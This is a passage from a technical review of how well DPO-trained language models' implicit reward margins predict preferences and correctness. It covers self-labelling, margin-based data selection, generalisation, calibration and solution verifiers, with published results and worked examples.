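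Fresh answers probably account for part of that gap, since the old pairs contain other models' writing. In a fairer control, the policy wrote new answers and was then prompted to score them. Zephyr reached 15.4% after one round of this, compared with 19.0% with DICE. Without the length penalty and old pairs, however, DICE reached only 13.3%, which is below the control.

### How labelling errors reinforce themselves

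A self-generated label contains no new information about what people prefer. Suppose a policy has a confidence of 0.6 that people prefer answer 1, and labels the pair accordingly. Even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated, labels like this will be wrong 40% of the time, but DPO treats them as certain and pushes the confidence towards 1. The next policy will appear to have much higher confidence, although nobody has checked the answer.

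Random labelling mistakes may cancel out over many similar pairs, but mistakes in the same direction do not. If a policy slightly overvalues long answers, it labels them as winners, learns to write longer ones and applies the same bias to the next batch. Answers from Spread Preference Annotation averaged 2,749 characters after two rounds, compared with 1,802 for the policy trained only on the seed pairs. The rise in length-controlled win rate suggests that the extra text was not all padding.

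Kim, Lee and colleagues try to limit the damage by finding doubtful labels during training. They take the 10% of pairs in which the policy has the least confidence in the assigned winner and lower the target for that winner from 1 to 0.9. This is still a very confident target for a pair that the policy can barely separate. The policy is also likely to share the mistakes of its predecessor, which assigned the labels. To get a more independent check, the method estimates what a more strongly trained policy would predict:

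$$\tilde h=(1+\lambda)\,h_\theta-\lambda\,h_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the scores that the current policy and its reference model give each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. With λ at 0.5, the formula extends the change from reference to policy by half. The result still comes entirely from the two models already in use, so a bias that training has introduced would grow along with everything else.

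The measured benefit was small. The length-controlled win rate was 14.4% without treatment of doubtful labels, 14.7% with the lower targets and 15.4% with the extrapolation as well. Choosing a different random set of 2,000 seed pairs changed the result by up to 2.6 points after two rounds, so these differences could be noise.

DICE mixes old preference pairs back in so that some of each round's labels come from outside the policy. Chen and colleagues tried different proportions over two rounds, and an even split of old and new pairs worked best for Zephyr. In the first round, this mixture scored 19.0%, almost the same as the 18.9% for new pairs alone. This is consistent with errors taking more than one round to build up. Even with both safeguards, Chen and colleagues found that DICE stopped improving after three rounds, and they warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the process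 collapse.

They also checked the labels against GPT-4o's judgements on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for another trained on 555,000 pairs. The comparison probably favoured the implicit reward, because the pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built, which contains the answers that the implicit reward, after the length penalty, scored furthest apart.

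### Choosing among pairs that already have labels

When a dataset already has labels, margins can help decide which pairs are worth training on. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use an existing DPO model and its reference model to compute the labelled winner's margin over the loser. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

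They justify this by arguing that a margin near zero marks a difficult borderline case, where the policy is most uncertain and can still improve. But they rank pairs by signed margin, so −4 comes before −0.2, and −0.2 before 0.2. A negative margin means that the DPO model disagrees with the label. If more than 10% of the pairs have negative margins, the selected tenth contains only disagreements, starting with the most confident ones. Disagreement is commonly that frequent. In the experiment by Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 29% of test pairs had a negative margin. The method therefore probably selects pairs on which the model and the label conflict, and few borderline cases.

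Training on the selected data gave better overall results than training on a random tenth of the data in every comparison. The first two columns of results below are for policies trained with DPO, and the last two are for explicit reward models scored on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Policy's length-controlled win rate: selected / random 10% | Same, full dataset | Reward model's accuracy: selected / random 10% | Same, full dataset |
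|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% / 16.6% | 17.8% | 70.6% / 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 20.6% / 19.6% | 18.1% | 75.9% / 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% / 17.5% | 18.4% | 73.3% / 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% / 18.6% | 18.7% | 75.2% / 73.9% | 75.6% |

The gain in overall accuracy did not extend to reasoning. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the full Skywork dataset gave 83.5% accuracy, a random tenth 63.4% and the tenth selected by margin 61.4%. The selected tenth also trailed the random one on reasoning for SHP and RLHFlow. Length explains part of the overall gain. Choosing the longest tenth of Skywork gave 73.0% overall accuracy, about a quarter of the way from random selection to selection by margin. Dividing the rewards by length before selecting lowered overall accuracy from 75.9% to 74.2%.

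Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from a conflict between two existing rules. One keeps pairs with a large explicit margin, where a separate reward model sees a clear difference. The other keeps pairs with a small implicit margin, where the policy does not yet see one. A pair on which both margins are large passes the first test and fails the second. Huang and colleagues combine the rules into a single score,

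$$M=|\text{explicit margin}|-|\text{implicit margin}|,$$

which is high when the reward model sees a clear difference that the policy has yet to learn. They need the score before training starts, when DPO's implicit rewards are all zero, so they use SimPO's average log-probability instead. The score therefore measures something closer to output probability than to a change made by preference training.

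Using the combined score to select 40% of the pairs in two datasets, rather than choosing 40% at random, raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points for Gemma 2 9B. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. The combined score also did better than either margin alone.

Selecting pairs on which the reward model and the policy disagree can favour mislabelled ones. In one pair from their data, the reward model rated the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the policy rated the right one 5.5 higher. A score that kept the signs would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would rank this mislabelled pair among the most valuable. Using absolute values reduces the score to 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. In the top tenth of pairs under each score, GPT-4's judgements matched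 the reward model's labels more often when the score used absolute values.

The rules disagree most about pairs with large margins. For four pairs in which the labelled winner's implicit margin is 4, 0.2, −0.2 and −4, they would choose as follows:

| Rule | First choice |
|---|---|
| Largest absolute margin (Muldrew and colleagues) | 4 and −4, equally |
| Smallest signed margin (Qi and colleagues) | −4, then −0.2 |
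| Explicit minus implicit margin (Huang and colleagues), if the explicit margins are equal | 0.2 and −0.2, equally |

The first two rules both target the pair at −4, although they look like opposites. Muldrew and colleagues choose pairs before anyone has labelled the answers, so they have to accept the pair at 4 as well. Huang and colleagues avoid both pairs.

Which rule is best depends on whether the label or the policy is more likely to be wrong when they disagree, which the margin alone cannot show. Suppose labels are right 90% of the time, the policy is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The label is then right in 79% of disagreements, so training on those labels should mostly correct the policy. If instead labels are right 80% of the time and the policy 90%, the label is right in only 31% of disagreements, and training on those labels would mostly teach the policy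 mistakes.

### Why better training does not validate the confidence

Most of these methods depend only on the order of the margins, so badly scaled confidences would not affect them. The methods of Muldrew, of Qi and of Kim, Lee and their colleagues would make the same choices even if every confidence of 0.6 became 0.98. The score from Huang and colleagues does depend on the scale, because it subtracts one kind of margin from another, but they tune β for good training results, not to match observed frequencies.

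Training can succeed without most individual confidences being right. The policy can learn the right direction from labels that are wrong 30% of the time, as long as the errors are random. Active learning is even designed to find mistakes, since it looks for pairs where the policy's confidence is high but the labeller disagrees.

A higher win rate after training does not show how often the original picks were right, or whether picks made with 0.9 confidence were right more often than those made with 0.6. Measuring either requires comparing the picks with labels from outside the training data.

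## How well the margin predicts preferences it was not trained on

A DPO-trained policy can be used to pick the better of two answers in two ways, and papers often give the two accuracy measures similar names. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy is more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. In the running example, answer 1 has the higher implicit reward (0.8 against 0.3) but a far lower log-probability (−52 against −14). If labellers prefer answer 1, the pair counts as right for reward accuracy and wrong for ranking accuracy.

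Reward accuracy tests margin confidence, but ranking accuracy does not. Zang and colleagues use a workaround for a missing reference model that makes the two measures the same, so a test of the "implicit reward" that uses this workaround measures ranking accuracy.

### Ranking by output probability

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied ranking accuracy because users see text sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. Most of the open models they tested, all trained with DPO or RLHF, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, one of these datasets, four well-known 7-billion-parameter models scored between 40% and 42%. Chosen answers tend to be longer, which explains part of the low scores, but dividing each answer's log-probability by its length raised them only to 53%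 or 54%.

The training objective does not force accuracy to be this low. Chen, Malladi and colleagues used the reference model's odds and the share of annotators who preferred each answer to calculate how an ideally trained policy would rank the same pairs. Its accuracy varies with β, but the median over a range of β values was 73% to 99%, depending on the model and whether they corrected for length.

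Researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (HH-RLHF) and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order.

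The log-odds identity explains why. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by log-odds of $c$, the margin has to reach $\beta c$ to reverse the order, which means that the loss on the pair must satisfy

$$-\log\sigma(m)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. In the running example, $c$ is 43 and β is 0.1, so the loss has to fall to 0.013 before the ranking changes. If $c$ were 100, it would have to reach 0.00005. Training usually stops long before the loss gets that low, because the policy has begun to overfit on other pairs. The pairs that were hardest to correct had substantially longer answers, as the formula predicts if the gap in log-probability grows with length.

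These results don't count against the margin, because a pair needs only a margin above 0 to be right by implicit reward, and the margins of many wrongly ranked pairs did rise during training. Higher ranking accuracy is also not always desirable. In the same experiments, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the policy's own answers rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept improving.

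### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar data

An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs is the natural benchmark for reward accuracy. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made this comparison with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained both kinds of model on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three base models:

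| Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On familiar data, the implicit reward and the explicit model performed equally well, with the explicit model winning 52% of the comparisons. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model won more than 90%. Two further experiments with Gemma 2B separated the possible causes. One changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. The other kept UltraFeedback's prompts but tested on answers written by newer models. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model in both. Across all five experimental settings, its accuracy was 3 percentage points lower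 on average and 7 points lower at most.

That difference is smaller than the drop in accuracy from moving to other datasets, which was about 13 points for the implicit reward and about 10 for the explicit model. Lin and colleagues did not measure calibration, but a drop this large can make the policy overconfident. Suppose a temperature fitted on familiar pairs gives an average confidence of 0.77. If the margins stay equally large on new data where accuracy is 63%, the policy is overconfident by 14 points.

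When both were trained on Chatbot Arena, Gemma 2B's implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model by about one point on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another collection of chat answers. On RewardBench, it scored 60.1% against the explicit model's 56.3%. When the training data was HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

Lin and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit rewards for labelling a policy's new answers. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 13.9% with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones. DICE had more success with implicit labels, but it also relied on a length penalty and old preference pairs.

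### Judging an answer without being able to write it

One proposed explanation for the weaker generalisation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn. The policy has to make correct answers more likely to give them a higher reward, so it seems to need to learn how to produce them. An explicit reward model only has to recognise correct answers, which for many problems is much easier than finding them.

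Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that this argument fails. Suppose one wants every correct answer to have an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Their theorem states that a policy can achieve this while its total probability of giving a correct answer satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

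An example can be constructed by multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect answers' probabilities unchanged, and dividing them all by the new total so that they sum to 1. The division affects all answers equally, so it cancels in the margin, which is exactly δ for every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. Because the new total is at least 1, the division cannot raise the probability of a correct answer, so the bound holds.

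With a β of 0.1 and a δ of 1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, the policy gives them at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Its implicit reward would rank every correct answer above the incorrect one, but the policy would almost never generate a correct answer. The factor grows with δ, and at a δ of 4 it is about 2 × 10¹⁷, enough to raise the same probability to 0.2%. But accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a tiny δ is enough for it to be perfect.

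Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no efficient general method of finding one is known. They trained Pythia 1B on pairs of a valid route and an invalid ordering of the same points. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward model did so 98.0% of the time. The policy generated no valid routes, even for networks in its training data.

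This shows that the need to generate text is not a general explanation for lower reward accuracy. The difficulty of generating text could still affect how well DPO-trained policies write.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the way each reward depends on the words of an answer. They analysed how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that training adjusts only the last layer of the network. For an explicit reward model, the change is

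$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar y},\,h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where η is the learning rate, $g$ is one minus the current confidence in the chosen answer $y_w$, and $h$ is the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is larger when two representations are more alike. So the reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation resembles the chosen answer's more than the rejected answer's. Since these representations largely capture meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen answer should benefit too.

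For the implicit reward, the step compares the answers token by token. Each pairing of a token $\bar y_j$ in the new answer with a token $y_k$ in the chosen one contributes the similarity of the text before them, multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\rho_{j,k}=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_j=y_k]-p(\bar y_j)-q(y_k)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

Here $p$ gives the policy's next-token probabilities at the position of $y_k$, $q$ gives those at the position of $\bar y_j$, and the first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The rejected answer contributes in the same way with the opposite sign.

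Suppose that at both positions the policy gives "agree" a probability of 0.5, "concur" 0.4 and one other word 0.1. The sum at the end of the coefficient is then 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42. If the chosen answer and the new answer both use "agree", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the new answer uses "concur" instead, it is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, so the chosen answer's contribution lowers the reward of an answer that means the same thing. Synonyms are especially prone to this because they are likely in the same places, where a higher probability for one leaves less for the other.

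In an even simpler case, where every answer is a single token, Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit reward cannot rank two tokens that never occurred in training. The log-odds between two tokens after the same prompt depend only on those tokens' own weights in the last layer, and training on a pair leaves the weights of all other tokens unchanged. For two unseen tokens, the policy's log-odds therefore stay equal to the reference model's, so the margin is exactly 0 and the confidence 0.5, however long training continues. An explicit reward model can still rank these tokens correctly if their representations differ in the same way as those of the good and bad answers in the training data.

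Real answers have many tokens and real training adjusts the whole network, so Razin and colleagues tested the theory on four small models. They asked each model whether it agreed with various statements, and wrote four answers expressing agreement, labelled as chosen, and four expressing disagreement, labelled as rejected. The explicit and implicit rewards both reached 100% accuracy on these answers, including on new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, accuracy stayed at 100% for the explicit rewards but fell to 2% for the implicit ones.

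An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. The implicit reward had systematically learned to prefer the paraphrased disagreement, as negative coefficients would predict. The size of the effect is not typical, because the whole dataset had only eight answers and the policy could easily fit their exact wording.

A more realistic experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training sets, UltraFeedback and RewardMATH, the second of which contains correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the tests of new wording used UltraFeedback test answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For the models trained on RewardMATH, the test of new wording used RewardBench's mathematics section, and the new subjects were chat and code.

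| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The most striking result is in the fifth row, where the implicit reward learned to separate correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly but was close to chance on a similar task with differently written solutions. The explicit model's accuracy did not drop on that task.

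The third row favours the implicit reward, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. This result may not hold in general. Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, and their Gemma 2B explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, against 71.7% for the implicit reward. The two studies' results also differ on UltraFeedback's own test pairs, where Lin and colleagues found a gap of under 2 points and Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10. Lin and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each kind of reward, which may have helped the implicit one.

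Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the gap. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close it, and neither did having the explicit models use the representation of every token rather than only the last. A third kind of reward model, which reads an answer and gives the probability of "Yes" when asked whether it is good, behaved like the explicit models. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to come from using the probabilities of the answer's own words as the score.

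### Preferences stated in the prompt

Whereas paraphrasing changes the words but not which answer is better, Zhou and Li's RMGAP test keeps the answers fixed and changes which one suits the user. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in style, for instance in formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote a separate prompt for each answer, describing a situation that answer would suit best. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. For mathematics and code, automatic checks ensured that the answers were correct, so only style determines which answer best suits the prompt.

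This design cancels out any fixed preference. A reward that always favours the longer or more formal answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other, so it gets exactly half the pairs right.

Tülu 3 8B DPO scored 55.4%, barely more than that. The best explicit model of similar size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 70.0%, but it has a different base model and different training data. The explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 family, a fairer comparison, scored 62.7%, so about half of the 15-point gap remains when the two models share a base. The DPO model's accuracy was similar in all four subject areas, ranging from 54.1% for reasoning to 56.4% for chat.

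The result suggests caution in using margin confidence to choose between answers for a particular user. The implicit reward may have learned which kinds of answer people usually prefer without learning to adjust when a user asks for something else in the prompt. However, both DPO models in the benchmark are older than the best explicit reward models.

### Why a large margin on a training pair is weak evidence

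Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how easily implicit and explicit rewards can memorise training labels. They chose the winner of each HH-RLHF training pair at random, so the labels contained no information about preferences. They then trained Pythia 1.4B on these pairs for three passes, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model, and repeated this for several values of β.

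The explicit model's training loss stayed near 0.69, the level of guessing. DPO's fell almost to zero, so the policy's confidence in nearly every randomly chosen winner was close to 1. On validation pairs with the original labels, the explicit model's loss also stayed near 0.69, while DPO's rose substantially because the policy had become confident on new pairs too, without any basis.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of adjustable parameters in the output layer, which is about 2,000 for the explicit model and 103 million for DPO. This is only part of the explanation, because both models also have more than a billion parameters below that layer, and large networks can usually memorise random labels if they train for long enough. The learning rate may also matter, since both models were trained at ten times the rate that the paper uses for DPO in its main controlled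 experiments. The test therefore shows that DPO memorises faster under these settings, but it doesn't show that an explicit model can't memorise.

On a training pair, a confidence of 0.99 in the labelled winner could mean that the policy has learned a general preference, or only that it has seen the pair. Training on random labels produced such confidences even though there was nothing general to learn. Margins on training pairs also call for caution because Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that much of their growth occurred on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. A negative margin after training is more informative, because it persisted even though training pushed against it. Such a pair may be mislabelled or unusually hard.

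Anyone using margins to assess a dataset should therefore compute them with a policy that was not trained on it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* does this with a five-group split. The split does not protect against reliance on wording, because pairs from one dataset often share authors and stock phrases.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward using labels generated by a larger reward model, so they knew the true preference probabilities. The explicit reward model's probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers to a prompt. The second result is more secure, because the paper's formula for DPO's probability in this comparison omits β. If the code omitted it too, that would distort the probabilities but not change the picks.

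### The margin between a judge's two verdicts

Some papers report that a log-probability margin is a good guide to accuracy, but they mean a different margin. In Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, a language model acts as a judge. The prompt contains a question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions for comparing them, and the model replies with a single letter. The confidence is

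$$c=\big|\log P(\text{A})-\log P(\text{B})\big|.$$

With Qwen3-14B as the judge, accuracy rose steadily with $c$ on three sets of preference pairs, covering general chat, code and mathematics. Zhu and colleagues use this to save computation. If $c$ is at least 5, meaning one verdict is at least 148 times as likely as the other, they keep the trained judge's immediate verdict. Otherwise the judge writes a comparison before giving a final verdict. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.8% with immediate verdicts only, 82.9% when the judge always wrote a comparison, and 81.1% when it did so only for pairs with $c$ below 5.

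Both margins are log-odds, so the sigmoid turns a value of 5 into 0.993 in either case. But they come from different calculations:

| | DPO's reward margin | CAMEL's verdict margin |
|---|---|---|
| Text whose probability counts | Every token of both answers | The single letter A or B |
| What the model reads | The prompt and one answer at a time | The prompt and both answers together |
| Reference model and β | Needed | Not needed |
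| Effect of swapping the answers | Only the sign changes | The size may change too |

A judge can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, because wording affects its verdict only through the model's interpretation of the answers. DPO's margin, however, is calculated directly from the probability of each word. Razin and colleagues identified this difference between implicit rewards and models that answer "Yes" or "No". The verdict margin is closer to P(True) than to an implicit reward, and its success is not evidence that DPO's margin also tracks accuracy.

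A verdict margin is not automatically reliable either. Zhang and colleagues prompted a much smaller model, Gemma 2B, to choose between A and B and compared its verdict probabilities with another model's preferences. Its accuracy was 52.2% and its ECE was 0.46. Training it for the task raised its accuracy to 68.3% and lowered its ECE to 0.32, while an explicit reward model reached 82.4% and 0.24. Even the explicit reward model was poorly calibrated. CAMEL's accuracy rises with $c$, so its margin is useful for ordering pairs, but this does not show that a verdict with a probability of 0.993 is right 99.3% of the time.

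## Tests against correct and incorrect answers

People sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a right one, especially when the wrong one is fluent and detailed. A policy can therefore predict preferences well and still be poor at identifying correct answers. Testing whether margin confidence tracks correctness requires pairs with one verifiably correct answer and one wrong answer.

### What a sound test needs

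Mathematics and code are convenient subjects because a program can label solutions as correct or incorrect, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against test cases. However, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Verifiers* that automatic checkers reject some correct solutions and accept some that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

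The same model should write the correct and incorrect answers, in the same format and at about the same length. If a strong model wrote the correct answers and a weak one the incorrect ones, the margin could reflect the strong model's style rather than correctness. The questions must not appear in the policy's training data, and some answers should be worded differently from the training answers. Otherwise the test could miss the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found in implicit rewards.

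Accuracy, AUROC and ECE should be reported separately, and estimating ECE reliably takes many pairs. With ten bins of 100 pairs each and an accuracy of about 80% in every bin, chance alone typically moves a bin's accuracy by about four percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated confidence would have a measured ECE of about 0.03.

The test also needs four baselines. The calculation already produces two of them, the policy's log-probabilities alone and the reference model's log-probabilities alone. If the reference model picks out correct answers just as well without any preference training, there is little reason to compute a margin. The other two baselines are asking the model whether each answer is correct and training an explicit reward model on the same pairs.

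None of the studies covered here applies this whole test to margin confidence. Razin and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration. *RewardUQ* measured ECE on RewardBench, where the two answers often differ in style as well as quality. Most of the other evidence is about how well implicit rewards rank answers, with little about the confidence itself.

### Pairs that differ mainly in correctness

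For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built pairs of answers that come close to this design. For mathematics and code, they had GPT-4o answer each problem several times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. For general questions, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. In one pair about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer differs only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A fourth section covers safety, where the right response is either to refuse or to help.

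Correct and incorrect answers are well matched in length, with full-length mathematical solutions averaging 720 tokens in both cases. GPT-4o also rewrote every answer in two plainer styles, one without formatting and one much shorter, so each problem gives nine comparisons. In three, both answers have the same style; in three, the correct answer is more elaborate; and in three, the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

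Liu and colleagues used this benchmark to compare DPO policies and explicit reward models from the Tülu 2.5 family, trained on the same four preference datasets. The table gives accuracy averaged over all subjects and styles:

| Preference data | DPO with reference model | DPO policy alone | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 54.4% | 60.1% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 53.6% | 56.9% |
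| Nectar | 58.8% | 44.6% | 54.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward on every dataset, by 2.0 to 5.3 points, although Lin and colleagues had found the reverse on most unfamiliar data. Removing the reference model lowered accuracy by 6.3 to 14.2 points.

Length probably explains much of that loss. The short answers to general questions average 40 tokens and the longer versions at least 351, so the summed log-probability will nearly always be higher for the short answer. Ranking by that sum therefore gives the wrong result when the correct answer is more elaborate and the right result when the incorrect answer is more elaborate. Its accuracy across the six comparisons between different styles is about 50%, however well the policy can distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Only the three same-style comparisons can measure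 that ability, but the published averages combine all nine.

Overall scores combine easy and hard subjects. Tülu 2 13B DPO, a related model scored with its reference model, reached 85.4% on safety but 51.4% on mathematics and 51.8% on code. With 529 mathematics problems and 228 code problems, neither result is distinguishable from guessing. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on style. It was 66.7% when both answers had the same style, 86.9% when the correct answer was more elaborate, and 37.7% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Explicit reward models also often missed GPT-4o's mistakes. Among the twenty best in 2024, the highest scores were 71.4% on mathematics and 59.4% on code.

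### Choosing one solution out of many

Several groups have trained policies on correct and incorrect solutions instead of general preferences, and used these policies as verifiers. A generator produces many solutions to a problem, the verifier scores each one, and the solution with the highest score becomes the answer. The usual measure, best-of-N, is the share of problems where that answer is correct.

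Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, trained such a verifier with DPO, using Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune a model on solved problems. This model later serves as DPO's reference.
2. Have a generator write 16 solutions to each training problem and check them automatically.
3. Retrain the generator on the correct solutions, and repeat the sampling for three rounds in total.
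4. Pair correct solutions with incorrect ones to the same problem, and train the verifier on these pairs with DPO.

At test time the generator wrote 128 solutions to each problem. Repeatedly drawing 64 of them at random would give a noisy estimate of best-of-64, so Hosseini and colleagues calculated the average over all possible draws. Number the $n$ solutions from the highest score to the lowest, and let $u_j$ be 1 if solution $j$ is correct and 0 if it is not. The average is then

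$$\sum_{j=1}^{n-k+1}u_j\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\binom{n-j}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the share of all draws of $k$ solutions in which solution $j$ has the highest score. Suppose there are four solutions, and the verifier ranks the two correct ones first and third. Of the six possible draws of two, the first-ranked solution has the highest score in three, the second in two and the third in one. A correct solution is therefore chosen in four of the six draws, so best-of-2 accuracy is 67%. Of the four pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution, the verifier ranks three properly, so pairwise accuracy is 75%. The two measures differ because best-of-2 includes draws with two correct or two incorrect solutions, where the verifier's choice makes no difference.

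Best-of-N suits implicit rewards because it only compares answers to the same prompt. But it does not show whether a large margin on one problem is more trustworthy than a small margin on another, which anyone using the confidence scores needs to know.

V-STaR solved 6 to 17 percentage points more mathematics problems, and 4 to 12 points more code problems, than either repeated training without a verifier or a verifier without repeated training. The DPO loss used the log-ratio between the verifier and the reference model, but the final ranking used only the verifier's likelihood. The gains are therefore evidence for training on correctness with DPO, but not for using the implicit reward as a score.

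Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models on correct solutions to get a reference model, then trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, with a β of 0.1. The policy's log-probability alone selected correct solutions better than the log-ratio between the policy and the reference did.

The two papers differ on how DPO verifiers compare with explicit ones. In *V-STaR*, the DPO verifier was clearly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where an explicit verifier trained on the same solutions gained nothing from more than four candidates per problem. In *Generative Verifiers*, the DPO verifier did worse than a model trained to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, while an explicit verifier came close to that model. Training settings may explain the disagreement. *V-STaR* used lightweight adapters for both kinds of verifier,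 whereas *Generative Verifiers* searched a wide range of learning rates and other settings for its explicit verifier.

Asking the model worked best when the model wrote out a check before answering. A verifier that averaged its "Yes" probability over 32 written checks raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, with 16 solutions per problem from Gemini 1.0 Pro. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each with a 20% discount, and a wrong solution gave $8 as the cost of both together. An explicit verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the verifier that wrote out its checks scored it 0.0015.

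### Reference-free verifiers for mathematics and code

In *Improving LLM Reasoning Through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of training verifiers on the same data. They collected about 160,000 correct and 101,000 incorrect mathematical solutions from four models, and trained Mistral 7B either as an explicit reward model or with preference methods. The preference-trained verifiers did better than the explicit reward model, and the preference methods without a reference model, including SimPO, did better than DPO.

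Liang and colleagues suggest that the reference model limits a verifier's performance because it keeps the policy close to a model that writes well, which a verifier does not need to do. They scored each solution by its likelihood under the preference-trained verifiers, so the comparison did not test DPO's log-ratio. This scoring fits SimPO better, because SimPO's implicit reward is an average log-probability.

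The SimPO verifier for mathematics, Math-Rev, helped weak generators most. For a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on GSM8K, accuracy on that dataset rose from about 40% with a single solution to 75% when the verifier chose from 100. For Llama 3 70B on MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 56.8% when the verifier chose from 64 solutions. Taking the most common answer among those 64 did better, at about 59%. A verifier with 7 billion parameters may be too weak to judge a much larger model's work on hard problems.

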